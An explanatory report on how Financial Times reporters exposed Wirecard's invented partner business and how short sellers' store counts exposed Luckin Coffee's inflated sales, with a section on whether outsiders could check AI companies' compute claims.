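# How short sellers and journalists exposed false figures at Wirecard and Luckin Coffee, and whether they could check AI compute claims

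## The two companies, the people meant to check them, and the outsiders who did

Shares in Wirecard, a German payments company, and Luckin Coffee, a Chinese coffee chain, crashed in the first half of 2020, when it emerged that both companies had reported business that did not exist. In each case the loudest public warning came from people with no official duty to give one. Reporters at the *Financial Times* worked from leaked Wirecard documents, and an anonymous team of investigators counted customers in Luckin's shops. The two cases give some idea of how well outsiders can detect false corporate figures. They also bear on the newer question of whether outsiders could check an AI company's claims about its chips, its data centres and the computing power behind its models.

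Wirecard, based in Aschheim near Munich, processed card payments for merchants and issued its own cards. It joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, in September 2018, when it was worth €24.6 billion, according to Fortune (2020). Wirecard attributed much of its revenue to partner firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines that supposedly processed card payments on its behalf. It told investors that about €1.9 billion from this business was in trustee accounts, which a third party held for the company. On 22 June 2020, in Wirecard's *Statement of the Management Board about the current situation of the Company* (2020), the board conceded a "prevailing likelihood" that the money did not exist and withdrew its earlier descriptions of the partner business as incorrect. Wirecard filed for insolvency three days later. A criminal trial has been running in Munich since December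 2022, and the court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026). In September 2026 the presiding judge said the court had found no sign of any real partner business, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. Markus Braun, the former chief executive, maintains that the business was real and that others diverted the profits without his knowledge.

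Luckin sold cheap coffee through a phone app, for pickup or delivery. It discounted so heavily that the reported average price per item was $1.54, while a latte was listed at $3.54. *The Big China Short* (Binder, 2020) reports that Luckin grew from nine shops at the end of 2017 to more than 4,500 in January 2020, and listed on the Nasdaq exchange in New York on 17 May 2019. The shops and customers were real, but Luckin invented a large part of its sales. Its own inquiry, described in *Luckin Announces the Substantial Completion of the Internal Investigation*, found that the fabrication began in April 2019 and inflated that year's net revenue by about 2.12 billion yuan, or roughly $300 million. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), brought fraud charges, which Luckin settled for $180 million without admitting or denying the allegations. Luckin survived,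 and the Yicai reporter 栾 (2026) wrote in *外卖大战不打了，瑞幸第三季度省了11个亿快递费* that it had 38,909 shops in its latest quarterly results and that its shares now trade over the counter, outside the main exchanges.

The SEC's *Luckin Coffee Agrees to Pay $180 Million Penalty* (2020) puts Luckin's overstatement of revenue at about 28% for the period ending June 2019 and 45% for the period ending that September. Luckin's inquiry found 0.70 billion yuan of false revenue in the third quarter, nearly $100 million of the $216 million it had reported. The 45% therefore seems to be the false share of reported revenue rather than a percentage of real sales, and real sales that quarter were only a little over half the reported figure.

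Wirecard's missing money and Luckin's false sales also call for different tests. One honest answer from the right bank can settle whether a balance exists. Luckin's false sales were mixed in with millions of real ones, so exposing them required measuring how much the company actually sold.

### How a company's figures are normally checked

A listed company's management prepares its accounts and is the first to bear responsibility for them. A board of directors oversees management, usually through an audit committee. The company hires and pays an outside accounting firm, the auditor, to test the accounts and give an opinion on whether they are sound. The auditor checks samples rather than every sale. The regulator (the SEC in the United States, BaFin in Germany) supervises what companies publish and can investigate and punish them. The stock exchange sets conditions for a listing, including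 audited accounts, and can halt trading in a share or remove it from the exchange.

This report calls auditors and regulators the official checkers because their formal duty is to test or supervise a company's figures. Regulators and exchanges rely heavily on accounts that an auditor has already passed, and the auditor relies on records supplied by management, so a forged document that deceives the auditor can mislead regulators and exchanges too. Checking is even harder across borders. Binder noted that neither the SEC nor the US body that oversees auditors had access to accounting documents in China, where all of Luckin's shops were.

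Auditors usually guard against forged cash records with a bank confirmation, in which they ask the bank for the company's balance and the bank replies directly to them. The current American rules are in *AS 2310*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets audit rules in the United States and inspects audit firms. The auditor must choose which balances to confirm, send the request and receive the reply without passing anything through the company. If the bank replies to someone else, the auditor must ask it to send the reply again, directly to the auditor. An oral answer doesn't count as a reply. An unexpected return address or a missing signature is a warning that somebody may have intercepted or altered the reply. According to the standard, a blank form on which the bank fills in the balance may give better evidence than one that already shows the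 company's figure and asks the bank to agree.

All this depends on asking the right party. In a trustee account, the trustee stands between the company and the bank, so a letter from the trustee is only as reliable as the trustee. *AS 2310* tells auditors to consider whether the party they ask has a reason to mislead them.

The PCAOB (2023) traced the practice of confirmation to an auditing treatise of 1912 and a rule of 1939. The rule required American auditors to confirm what customers owed, after McKesson & Robbins had reported fraudulent inventories and customer debts. Confirming cash remained only a custom for much longer. Many large audit firms recommended or required it, but the PCAOB's own standard required it (or direct access to the bank's records) only for financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. PCAOB inspectors had meanwhile found auditors who let a company's own staff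 help send or receive the confirmation letters. These rules did not cover Wirecard's audit because its shares were not registered in the United States, but the PCAOB cited the case as one reason why well-executed confirmations of cash matter.

On 18 June 2020 Wirecard announced that its auditor, EY, had finally identified "spurious balance confirmations" for the €1.9 billion. DW's *Wirecard shares plunge as €1.9 billion goes missing* (2020) reported that the shares lost two thirds of their value within half an hour. By the next day, after denials from two Philippine banks, BDO and BPI, Fortune put the company's value at about €3.4 billion. Luckin's auditor can claim some credit too, since the SEC said the misconduct came to light during the annual audit. But the anonymous report had already been public for nearly seven weeks when Luckin's board set up its investigating committee on 19 March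 2020.

### What short sellers and journalists stand to gain

The outside parties in this report are journalists, short sellers, researchers and campaign groups. They have no duty to check a company's figures and no right to see its books, but they can knock on doors, buy coffee and read what a whistleblower (an insider who passes on evidence of wrongdoing) sends them. This work is slow and expensive, so they need a reason to do it.

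For a short seller the reason is money. Short selling means borrowing a share, selling it, and buying it back later to return to the lender. Suppose an investor borrows a share and sells it for 100. The price drops, and the investor buys a share back for 60, returns it, and pays the lender a fee of 3 for the loan. The profit is 100 − 60 − 3 = 37. In general:

profit = sale price − repurchase price − cost of borrowing

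Borrowing a share costs more the longer the loan lasts, and the borrower also owes the lender any dividend paid in the meantime.

The same formula shows that a short seller can lose far more than they can gain. A share price cannot go below zero, so the short seller in this example can never make more than 100, less costs. But the price has no upper limit. If it climbs to 250, the investor must still buy a share at that price to return it, and loses 153 including costs. An ordinary buyer who paid 100 can lose at most 100. The SEC's *An Introduction to Short Sales* warns investors of "the possibility of unlimited losses".

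Luckin's share price shows the risk of shorting a fraud too early. The shares traded at around $20 after the listing in May 2019, and the company later found that the fabrication had already begun by then. An investor who saw through it and sold short at $20 would have had a paper loss of $31 a share when the price rose to just above $51 in January 2020. Brokers demand more collateral as such losses grow, and many investors could not have held on. The price later fell below $5, so a short seller who did hold on would have made about $15 a share before costs.

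An activist short seller tries to shorten the wait by publishing the evidence. The investor first bets against the share and then releases a critical report, hoping that other investors will read it and sell. According to Binder, the research on Luckin came from a short seller who feared for the safety of staff in China and asked Carson Block of the American firm Muddy Waters to publish it. Block declined at first, but later obtained a copy and had his team examine it. On 31 January 2020 he posted it online and disclosed that his firm had bet against Luckin. The shares immediately fell 27%, then recovered some of the loss. Block estimated that research on that scale could cost more than $500,000. No client pays for it, so the short seller has to recover the cost from a fall in the share price.

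This profit motive is also the main reason to distrust a short seller's report, because the short seller gains from a fall in the share price whether the report is true or merely persuasive. American law forbids short sales meant to manipulate a share's price, but readers on the day of publication have no easy way to tell an honest report from a dishonest one except by looking at its evidence. A short seller's accusation remains an allegation until a court, a regulator or the company itself confirms it.

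A journalist who exposes a fraud gains reputation, and the newspaper gains readers, but neither is supposed to bet on the company's shares, and a story that turns out to be wrong can bring a correction, a lawsuit or the end of a career. This makes a newspaper a more trustworthy accuser than a short seller. It may also make it slower, because an editor facing a libel claim will want more proof than an investor who already believes the shares are worthless. A short seller also needs a company whose shares are publicly traded and available to borrow, and a fraud large enough to move the price. A journalist can write about a private company or a government department, as long as readers will care.

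### Three kinds of claim about AI compute

Most AI models are trained and run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that carry out very many simple calculations at once. These calculations are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which chip makers advertise in FLOP per second.

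A rough estimate of training compute multiplies four things together:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed actually achieved × training time in seconds

In a made-up example, 10,000 GPUs, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, run for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% of their peak, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Together they perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An outsider who wanted to check that total would need to know or guess the number of GPUs, their peak speed, how long they ran and the percentage of peak they reached.

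Companies make at least three kinds of claims about AI hardware, and the motive for lying would differ for each. The first kind is about capacity, meaning how many chips or how much electrical power a company has or will have. Investors and customers reward big numbers, so companies are tempted to exaggerate, much as Wirecard and Luckin were. The second kind is about where chips were sold. Governments restrict exports of advanced chips to some countries, and a dealer trying to evade the restrictions may report the right number of chips but the wrong destination.

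The last sort concerns how much compute trained a particular model. Some laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on extra duties. If the threshold were 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer in the example above would exceed it, but could avoid the extra duties by reporting 6,000 chips instead of 10,000, which would lower its declared total to about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ordinary financial audits offer little protection against this because auditors test amounts of money, and a company's accounts may well show what it spent on chips without showing what the chips computed.

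Wirecard and Luckin overstated their figures, whereas an AI developer avoiding regulation would understate its compute. That changes both what an outsider has to find and what the outsider could gain by finding it. The question is whether people working for profit or reputation, who caught the overstatements, could also catch an understatement.

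## How leaked documents exposed Wirecard's invented business

Critics published doubts about Wirecard from 2008. For ten years they worked mainly from public records, which could show that the accounts looked odd but not that anybody had forged them. In late 2018, staff in Singapore began passing internal files to the *Financial Times*. Wirecard called the documents fakes, so the reporters had to check them against people and places outside the company.

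### How the scheme worked

When a shopper pays by card, a firm called an acquirer collects the money for the shop and keeps a fee. Acquirers need a licence from Visa, Mastercard or another card network. Wirecard's own bank had one, but Wirecard told investors that in some places it lacked the expertise or local authorisation to process payments itself. In those places it supposedly sent customers to partner firms, which handled the payments and owed Wirecard a commission. Such an arrangement can be genuine, but it is also well suited to fraud, because the company can record sales without handling any payments itself, and a partner's statement of what it processed can be enough to support them.

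The partners in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines accounted for most of Wirecard's reported profit. The best documented is Al Alam Solutions in Dubai. McCrum (2019), in *Wirecard’s suspect accounting practices revealed*, published an internal overview that credited Al Alam with €265 million of Wirecard's revenue in 2016 (a quarter of the total) and €173 million of its profit before interest, tax and write-downs (more than half). Yet Al Alam had supposedly processed only €4.2 billion of the group's payments, which totalled about €62 billion. On those figures, Wirecard made a profit of about €4.10 on every €100 that Al Alam processed, and less than 30 cents on every €100 that went through the rest of the group. Some merchants pay high fees because their business is risky, but a margin at least thirteen times as high, after Al Alam had taken its cut, would need a very good explanation.

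Invented profits also leave a company short of cash, and the trustee accounts hid that shortfall. Suppose a company records a €10 million commission that no partner owes. Its accounts now show €10 million more in sales and a €10 million claim on the partner. Eventually an auditor will ask why the partner hasn't paid. The company then records that the partner has paid the money into a trustee account, which replaces the claim with €10 million in cash. The books balance throughout, although no money has moved. Dan McCrum, the *Financial Times* reporter who led the investigation, recalled that the partners earned Wirecard huge profits but never seemed to pay it anything. He said this in a class for the Global Investigative Journalism Network, which is described in its article *How the Financial Times Exposed a Billion-Dollar Fraud*.

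In round-tripping, a company sends real money to another firm, which passes it on, perhaps through several more, until it comes back labelled as payment for a sale. The bank statements are authentic and show a customer paying, but the company has only received its own money. McCrum's *Wirecard: the timeline* (2020) describes a suspected round-tripping plan in Singapore to send money to India through third parties.

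Acquisitions gave the story further support. Wirecard raised €500 million from shareholders between 2011 and 2014 and bought little-known payments companies across Asia. In October 2015 it announced its largest takeover yet, of Indian payments businesses for €340 million. GMT Research's *Wirecard AG* cites a later article by the Foundation for Financial Journalism, which reported that the main Indian company had been valued at only €46 million shortly before. A purchase at seven times that value can help a fraud by giving investors a reason to expect growth in a region they cannot easily inspect, and by explaining where the company's cash has gone. The sellers may also pass some of the money on. But an outsider cannot tell from the price alone whether the buyer was dishonest or foolish. McCrum looked for further signs in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, where he could see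 that small companies had put up glossy new websites and taken on a new line of business just before Wirecard bought them.

Wirecard also had a real payments business. Its clients included the supermarket chains Aldi and Lidl and nearly 100 airlines, so anyone who checked a well-known customer would have found a genuine one. In 2017 it claimed to serve 33,000 large and medium-sized businesses and 170,000 small ones. But after the collapse, City AM's *Wirecard ‘relied on small number of customers’* reported on an internal spreadsheet in which just 100 customers made up more than half of that year's sales.

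### Doubts from public records

In 2008, the head of a German shareholders' association made the first public attack on Wirecard, suggesting that its balance sheet contained irregularities. German authorities eventually prosecuted two men who had held positions in the shares without disclosing them. Wirecard similarly accused its later critics of trying to profit from a fall in its share price.

Some of Dan McCrum's sources were short sellers. Dominic Ponsford of Press Gazette (2021) reports that the *Financial Times* investigation began when a hedge fund manager asked McCrum whether he would be interested in "some German gangsters". A second short seller suggested to McCrum that Wirecard was an accounting fraud, and another theory was that it laundered money. McCrum told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that he treated short sellers as secret sources and generally checked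 their claims in company registries instead of quoting them.

The resulting series, "House of Wirecard", began in April 2015 on Alphaville, the paper's markets blog. It pointed to inconsistencies in the accounts, including an apparent €250 million hole in the balance sheet. McCrum could not yet prove fraud, and publishing an accusation without proof is risky under English libel law, so he avoided the word and presented the company as a puzzle. Wirecard combined a bank with a payments business, which made its accounts hard to compare with a rival's and allowed it to answer any critic by saying they had misunderstood the accounts.

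In November 2015, the research firm J Capital reported that it had visited Wirecard's Asian operations and found very little activity. Wirecard said that short sellers had paid for the report. Analysts from investment banks toured the Asian offices and gave a favourable account, but this was weaker evidence than J Capital's, because a host can fill an office for a guided tour and staff at their desks don't show how many payments the company handles.

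In February 2016, anonymous short sellers published a dossier under the name Zatarra Research & Investigations, accusing Wirecard of money laundering, among other things. Wirecard denied the accusations, and BaFin opened an investigation into Zatarra for suspected market manipulation. Someone soon revealed online that the London investor Matthew Earl was behind the name, and posted surveillance photographs of him. Zatarra was right that something was badly wrong at Wirecard, but the company collapsed four years later because it had invented business, which is a different offence from money laundering. Readers in 2016 also had to decide whether to believe anonymous short sellers who stood to gain if the shares fell.

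McCrum linked to the dossier in a short blog post without first asking the *Financial Times*'s lawyers. Wirecard's lawyers argued that the link made the newspaper responsible for any libel in the dossier, and the legal threat stalled his coverage for more than a year. The link also let Wirecard's publicists say that McCrum either was working with short sellers or had been misled by them. During 2017 the company's reported cash flow improved, EY approved the accounts, and the share price more than doubled.

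### The Singapore files

The evidence that changed this came from Wirecard's own lawyers. In March 2018, legal staff at its Asian headquarters in Singapore began investigating three members of the finance team after a colleague reported the suspected round-tripping plan. Pav Gill was then head of legal for the Asia-Pacific region. An outside law firm examined the case and mentioned evidence of "serious offences of forgery and/or of falsification of accounts" in its preliminary report, according to the *Financial Times*. A presentation to Wirecard's most senior managers on 8 May 2018 was based on that report.

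After months with no public word of the investigation, whistleblowers approached the paper in October 2018 because they feared that someone had suppressed it. Gill's mother, who had read McCrum's earlier articles, had made the first contact by writing to him, and then urged her alarmed son to meet him. So although the 2015 series had not proved fraud, people inside the company had learned from it which reporter would listen to them.

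The first document McCrum received was the outside law firm's report, marked as legally privileged. Courts protect confidential advice between lawyers and their clients, so Wirecard could have asked a judge to block a story that relied on the report. McCrum looked for the same facts in a file without that label and found them in a slide presentation by another Wirecard lawyer. He read the material in a windowless room on a computer with no internet connection, and printed it on an old black-and-white printer because modern colour printers can add tiny dots that reveal where and when a page was printed.

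On 30 January 2019 the paper reported that Wirecard's Singapore office had used forged and backdated contracts to raise its revenue. DW reported that a whistleblower had accused Edo Kurniawan, a senior finance executive, of ordering the transactions. Wirecard's shares fell 13% that day, according to DW's *Wirecard shares tumble amid fraud accusations* (2019). The paper then published an article on the law firm's findings, and in February Singapore police raided Wirecard's offices. By then the share price had fallen 40%, to €97.

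These documents were strong evidence of a small fraud. The four transactions at the centre of the police investigation totalled about €2 million, which Wirecard called immaterial for a company of its size. McCrum thought this missed the point, because a finance department that forges contracts for small sums may also forge them for large ones. He wanted to know why its staff had forged contracts for so little and why nobody had dismissed them. Kurniawan was still in his post and working on the annual audit when the newspaper published its story. However, the Singapore files did not yet show that more than half of Wirecard's profits might be false.

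### Testing the files in the outside world

In March 2019 the paper revealed that outside partners handled about half of Wirecard's business, and it then sent reporters to visit them. At one partner's address in the Philippines, a retired seaman and his family were puzzled to learn that their home was supposed to be an international payments business. In Manila, Stefania Palma visited the office of a more important partner, which shared its space with a tour bus company, and nobody there seemed to process payments. Al Alam's office in Dubai was real but small, and a former employee said it had six or seven staff.

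A visit can show that a company is not doing what it claims at a particular address, but the work could still be going on elsewhere, and a few people with good software can process many payments. Checking with Visa and Mastercard was a better test, because an acquirer needs a relationship with them wherever its staff work. Neither had any record of Al Alam. Wirecard's only possible answer was that Al Alam passed the payments on to other, licensed firms.

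Wirecard's internal financial reports for 2016 and 2017 named 34 clients whose payments had supposedly gone through Al Alam. In the most thorough test, the reporters tried to reach all of them. The clients' reported payments came to about €350 million a month, or €4.2 billion a year, which was the full amount that Al Alam had supposedly handled in 2016. The list therefore covered practically all of Al Alam's claimed business, so the reporters did not have to worry about whether their sample was typical.

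| What the *Financial Times* found | Clients | Innocent explanation that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Had never heard of Al Alam | 15 | Wirecard might have used a partner without telling the client |
| Appeared to have shut down | 8 | The name might stand for some other client |
| Reporters could not trace or contact them | 5 | The name might be incomplete or an internal label |
| Did not reply, or declined to discuss it | 6 | Silence proves nothing either way |

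The explanation for the 15 clients who had never heard of Al Alam looks weak. Only four of them said they were using Wirecard at the time. One was CCBill, an American payments processor that had supposedly sent Al Alam €24 million a month. CCBill's chief operating officer said it had no connection with Al Alam, and that someone in his position would expect to know where its transactions went. The founder of Gaming Network Solutions, a Philippine company, said it had stopped handling real-money bets on 30 June 2016, but the spreadsheets showed €2 million of its payments going through Al Alam every month in 2017.

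The defunct companies were even harder to explain. Cymix Prepaid, an Irish card business, appeared in early 2017 with payments of about €46 million every 30 days, more than an eighth of Al Alam's monthly total, but Irish company records show that it went into liquidation in 2012. McCrum warned that the paper might have contacted the wrong "Medline", since more than 1,000 companies have that word in their names. That doubt does little to weaken the evidence, because so many of the other matches fail.

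Wirecard alleged that the spreadsheets were forged, in which case this evidence would have counted for little. The paper responded on 15 October 2019 by publishing three of them, along with messages between the finance staff who had worked on them. In one exchange, during the final days of the 2017 audit, a manager said that EY had asked for a large table and remarked on the "massive effort" going into it. A forger would have had to invent these messages as well as the figures.

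Wirecard first dismissed the documents as fake. As the questions continued, it said that its financial reports usually grouped clients together and that even authentic spreadsheets might use aliases for customers' names. It added that customers normally dealt only with Wirecard, which combined the services of several firms. Aliases could in principle explain why a defunct company was on the list, but they would also mean that a table prepared for the auditor did not name the real customers. Another *Financial Times* article that week, *Wirecard: the unanswered questions* (2019), noted that Wirecard's latest statement seemed to abandon the claim of forgery.

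Reporters could not verify Wirecard's cash because banks do not tell journalists how much a customer has on deposit. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that Wirecard appeared to count funds in trustee accounts as part of its own cash. Readers then knew which funds to question, but only someone entitled to the account information could ask the banks whether the funds existed.

### Lawyers, detectives and a secret recording

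Wirecard began fighting its critics when the first articles appeared in 2015, hiring the London law firm Schillings and the public relations firm FTI Consulting. In 2016 a private investigations agency drew up plans to target the *Financial Times* and a group of London financiers. Journalists and short sellers then began to receive emails designed to trick them into giving up their passwords, in a hacking campaign that lasted for years. McCrum told the Committee to Protect Journalists that the Toronto research group Citizen Lab had traced a gang of hackers for hire in India, and that one cluster of the gang's targets was related to Wirecard. That links the hacking to Wirecard's critics but doesn't establish who paid for it.

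In 2019 Wirecard sued the *Financial Times* in Germany for misuse of trade secrets. It also repeatedly said that the newspaper relied on fabricated documents. The two claims are hard to reconcile if they concern the same documents, because fabricated documents would not contain Wirecard's real secrets. Wirecard also went to court that year to challenge the police investigation in Singapore, where prosecutors called the challenge "an abuse of process".

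Wirecard's most damaging charge was that reporters were helping short sellers to manipulate the market. In July 2019 the *Financial Times* sent Wirecard questions about the Dubai partner. Wirecard replied with a secret recording in which a London financier claimed to know in advance when stories would appear. Rami El Obeidi, a former head of Libyan foreign intelligence, had overseen the sting operation that produced the recording. The German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported Wirecard's allegation. According to McCrum, about 30 private detectives in London were at one point trying to catch him and his colleagues with their sources.

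The charge was believable because short sellers had supplied the first tips, and the 2016 blog post had sent readers to a short seller's dossier. Taking tips is ordinary journalism, but the dispute was over whether reporters had told traders when stories would run, which would have been corrupt. The paper hired another law firm, RPC, whose two-month review found no evidence of collusion between the paper's reporters and market participants. A sceptic could object that the paper had chosen and paid its own investigator. Publishing the spreadsheets in October was a better answer, because readers could then examine the evidence without having to trust the paper, the short sellers or Wirecard.

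The campaign still gave the company more time. Press Gazette points out that one of the world's largest technology investors put about $1 billion into Wirecard while the newspaper had to prove that it was not corrupt.

### Why the shares held up

Wirecard's shares peaked at €191 in August 2018, fell to €97 in February 2019, and climbed back to about €140 by October, valuing the company at €17 billion. The October spreadsheets cut the share price by more than 20% during the first day, according to Reuters' *Wirecard rejects FT report as shares drop* (2019). Three days later, BNN Bloomberg's *US$16-billion Wirecard has some Byzantine accounting* (2019) judged the company's response unconvincing but still put the company's value at €14 billion.

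A simple calculation gives an idea of what investors were thinking. Assume that the shares would be worth nothing if the business was a fraud, and that the articles changed nothing except how likely that seemed. Then:

value after ÷ value before = (1 − chance of fraud after) ÷ (1 − chance of fraud before)

Here 14 ÷ 17 is about 0.82. Investors who had previously seen no risk of fraud would now have put the risk at about 18%, and those who had already put it at 20% would have raised it to 34%. The assumptions are crude, but on either figure investors still thought Wirecard was more likely sound than not. Days earlier, a newspaper had shown that many of the customers behind half of Wirecard's 2016 profit had closed down or had never heard of the firm that supposedly served them.

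One reason is that the evidence arrived in pieces. The Singapore contracts were clearly suspicious but small, and Markus Braun, the chief executive, could dismiss them as a local problem caused by fast growth. The partner business was large, but the evidence about it was less direct, and Wirecard could reply that outsiders didn't understand how payments worked. Only a reader who put the two together had grounds to suspect that the finance staff had invented profits on a large scale.

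Respected institutions also seemed to vouch for Wirecard. When it joined the DAX in 2018, funds that track the index had to buy its shares. By the time EY approved the 2018 accounts in April 2019, BaFin had banned new bets against the shares for two months and pursued journalists, which suggested that the German state regarded the critics as the problem. That same month, Wirecard announced €900 million from SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, on the day the paper published its article on the three partners. In September the rating agency Moody's classed a €500 million issue of Wirecard bonds as investment grade, meaning fairly unlikely to default.

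An index selects companies by the market value of their shares, and a credit rating relies heavily on audited accounts, so neither shows whether a partner in Dubai has customers. Investors could easily mistake these, along with SoftBank's backing, for several independent checks. That backing was also weaker than it looked. The money came as a convertible bond, a loan that the lender may exchange for shares, and by September Credit Suisse had sold that bond on to other investors.

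After the October articles, Wirecard, under pressure from its shareholders, appointed the accounting firm KPMG to carry out a special audit and predicted that the audit would clear it. This gave investors who were inclined to believe Braun another reason to hold their shares until the result came in.

### June 2020 and the Munich trial

In April 2020, KPMG reported that it could not verify the partner profits. It also questioned €1 billion of cash for which the only evidence was documents from a trustee in Singapore. That trustee had cut its ties with Wirecard around the time the special audit began. In March, EY had received papers, supposedly from a new trustee in the Philippines, that listed €1.9 billion in accounts at two banks there. On 16 June, both banks told EY that the papers were spurious.

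Two days later, the company announced that the money was missing and suspended Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer, who had overseen the Asian business. Braun resigned on 19 June, and the police arrested him on 23 June. Marsalek fled and has not faced trial. The *Financial Times* never had access to the trustee accounts, but its October articles created the pressure for a special audit. After that audit, a trustee's letter was no longer enough to show that the money existed.

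A judge in Singapore has since sent the businessman Henry O'Sullivan and others to prison, according to SdK's *Gericht in Singapur verurteilt u.a. Henry O’Sullivan zu Haftstrafe*, a newsletter for Wirecard's shareholders. On 5 September 2024, a civil court in Munich ordered former board members to pay €140 million plus interest, according to Baker McKenzie's *Wirecard board members liable for EUR 140 million* (2025). Finextra's *Wirecard executives landed with €140 million damages bill in civil suit* reports that Braun and two colleagues were liable for losses on a $100 million unsecured loan and on bonds. Both had gone to a purported partner in Singapore just months before the collapse.

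The criminal trial in Munich covers the whole scheme. According to BTA's *Germany Trial* (2024), the prosecution alleges that Braun and two other former managers had falsified the accounts since 2015 and defrauded banks of €3.1 billion. The main witness, Oliver Bellenhaus, is also a defendant. He ran Wirecard's business in Dubai and has confirmed the central charges. According to Börsen-Zeitung, he reached an agreement at the start of the trial, which gives the other defendants a reason to question his motives. Braun and the third defendant, a former head of accounting, deny the charges.

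Braun says that Marsalek, Bellenhaus and others diverted the partners' profits. In *Stellungnahme zur Anklage*, his written reply to the charges, he claims that Bellenhaus destroyed data to conceal the theft and then lied that the partners had never had any business. He also complains there that the German parliament's inquiry produced a report of more than 2,200 pages without examining any partner's bank account.

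The demand to follow the money was fair, but the theory that thieves diverted commissions also has to explain the customers. There would have been commissions to steal only if real merchants had made real payments, and most of the clients the *Financial Times* reached in 2019 did not know of Al Alam. The destroyed data fits both theft and an invented business, since a fraudster would want to hide either.

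When the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, dismissed the partner business in September 2026, he said extensive investigation had found no sign of the alleged embezzlement either. The court called Braun's account speculative and internally inconsistent, Ostfriesen-Zeitung reported. Födisch also warned the defendants that the court could confiscate the proceeds if they were convicted, nearly €39 million in Braun's case. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026) reported that Braun, who has been in custody since July 2020, was still telling the court in November that Marsalek had deceived him. It also said that about 50,000 shareholders would probably recover nothing.

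The court plans to give its verdict in January 2027, after more than 300 days of hearings, according to Rhein-Zeitung. Before then, Braun wants a full day in court for his closing statement, Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reported.

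## How counting customers exposed Luckin Coffee's inflated sales

The investigators who exposed Luckin worked with almost no inside documents. Every quarter, Luckin published the number of items an average shop sold in a day, and the investigators sent people into the shops to measure it. Luckin reported 444 for the third quarter of 2019, but the investigators estimated 263. Luckin's corrected accounts, published 17 months later, imply almost exactly the number the investigators had estimated.

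Sales per shop mattered because Luckin was losing money on every cup. Vagle, Stapleton and Taylor (2021), in *Luckin Coffee*, a Wharton School case study, put the average price in early 2019 at 9.02 yuan a cup and the shop's cost per cup at 13.26 yuan. About 62% of that cost was fixed, such as rent and wages, so Luckin could lower the cost per cup by selling more. To make a profit, it needed busier shops and customers who would pay more. It seemed to have both in November 2019, when Luckin Coffee (2019) reported product sales more than six times those of a year earlier and a shop-level profit margin of 12.5%, before head office costs. The share price rose more than 160% in a little over two months.

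### Ninety-two staff, 1,418 helpers and a lot of video

For *Luckin Coffee* (2020), the anonymous 89-page report that Muddy Waters published in January 2020, investigators used 92 full-time and 1,418 part-time staff. Their basic unit was the store-day, meaning one shop observed for one full day of opening hours. An observer usually sat in view of the collection counter, filmed from opening to closing (11.5 hours on average) and counted the customers who picked something up. When a courier arrived, the observer counted paper bags instead, since one courier may carry several orders. A large order can fill more than one bag, so this rule was more likely to overcount orders than undercount them.

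The investigators then compared each count with the video and threw out the whole day if more than ten minutes of footage was missing. They kept 981 (54%) of the 1,832 store-days they attempted. These covered 620 shops in 38 cities and produced 11,260 hours of video.

The shops handed over an average of 251.2 orders on weekdays and 199.4 on weekend days. Some shops close at weekends, and the investigators calculated that the average shop opened on 1.79 of the two days. Over a whole week that gives:

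(251.2 × 5 + 199.4 × 1.79) ÷ 7 ≈ 230.4 orders a day

An order can contain more than one item. From customers' receipts, the investigators put the average at 1.14:

230.4 × 1.14 ≈ 263 items a day

Luckin's figure of 444 items a day per shop was 69% higher than the investigators' count. For the fourth quarter, Luckin had published only a revenue forecast, so the investigators divided it by a likely price and the number of shops. The forecast implied that each shop was selling 483 to 506 items a day, and the middle of that range was 88% above their count.

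### Could the sample have misled them?

Shops varied enormously. An office shop in Beijing handed over 24 orders one Saturday, while a shop in Chengdu handed over 1,155 on a Thursday. With only a few shops, the average could easily have been far off by bad luck. A rule of thumb shows how much luck matters in a larger sample:

margin of error ≈ 2 × typical spread ÷ √(number of observations)

The investigators' list suggests that daily orders per shop had a standard deviation of about 150. Two days at the same shop tend to be alike, so it is safer to use the 620 shops as the sample size than the 981 store-days. The margin of error for the average is then 2 × 150 ÷ √620, or about 12 orders a day. Luckin's claim of 444 items per shop per day implied about 389 orders, 159 more than the observers counted. Chance variation in the sample cannot explain a gap that large, so if the count was badly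 wrong, the observers must have chosen unrepresentative shops or days, or missed many customers.

The investigators chose shops to match Luckin's mix of cities and locations. They found 4,409 of its 4,507 shops on the company's app, 56% of them in office buildings and 26% in shopping malls. Of the completed store-days, 60% were in office buildings and 27% in malls. The sample matched the mix of cities less closely. Shanghai had 12% of the shops and 13% of the store-days, but Hangzhou had 5% of the shops and only about 1.5% of the store-days (15 of 981). Still, no plausible difference between cities would explain the gap between 263 and 444.

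The sample was less representative by age, with too many older shops. Shops that had opened by May 2019 made up 59% of the chain but 77% of the completed store-days, and the newest shops barely featured. This probably favoured Luckin, because a new shop needs time to find regular customers. On the investigators' list, the forty shops with the lowest identity numbers and a weekday count, presumably among the first to open, averaged about 350 orders, while those with the highest numbers averaged fewer than 200. Age may not fully explain the difference, since many of the early shops were in Beijing and Shanghai, but the excess of older shops is unlikely to have made Luckin look worse than it was.

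The discarded days are more worrying, since the investigators lost nearly half their data. Some recordings failed because equipment broke, others because Luckin's staff asked the observer to leave. If that happened mostly in busy shops, the remaining days would be too quiet. The investigators showed that the failed days resembled the successful ones in city, location and age of shop, but this does not prove that the shops were equally busy. A better test is to ask how busy the discarded days would have needed to be for Luckin's figure to be right:

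(444 × 1,832 − 263 × 981) ÷ 851 ≈ 653 items a day

For the claim to hold, the discarded days would have had to be about two and a half times as busy as the days that were kept. According to Vagle and colleagues, Luckin's management hoped that a mature shop might sell up to 600 to 650 items a day in the long term. The average discarded day would already have had to exceed that.

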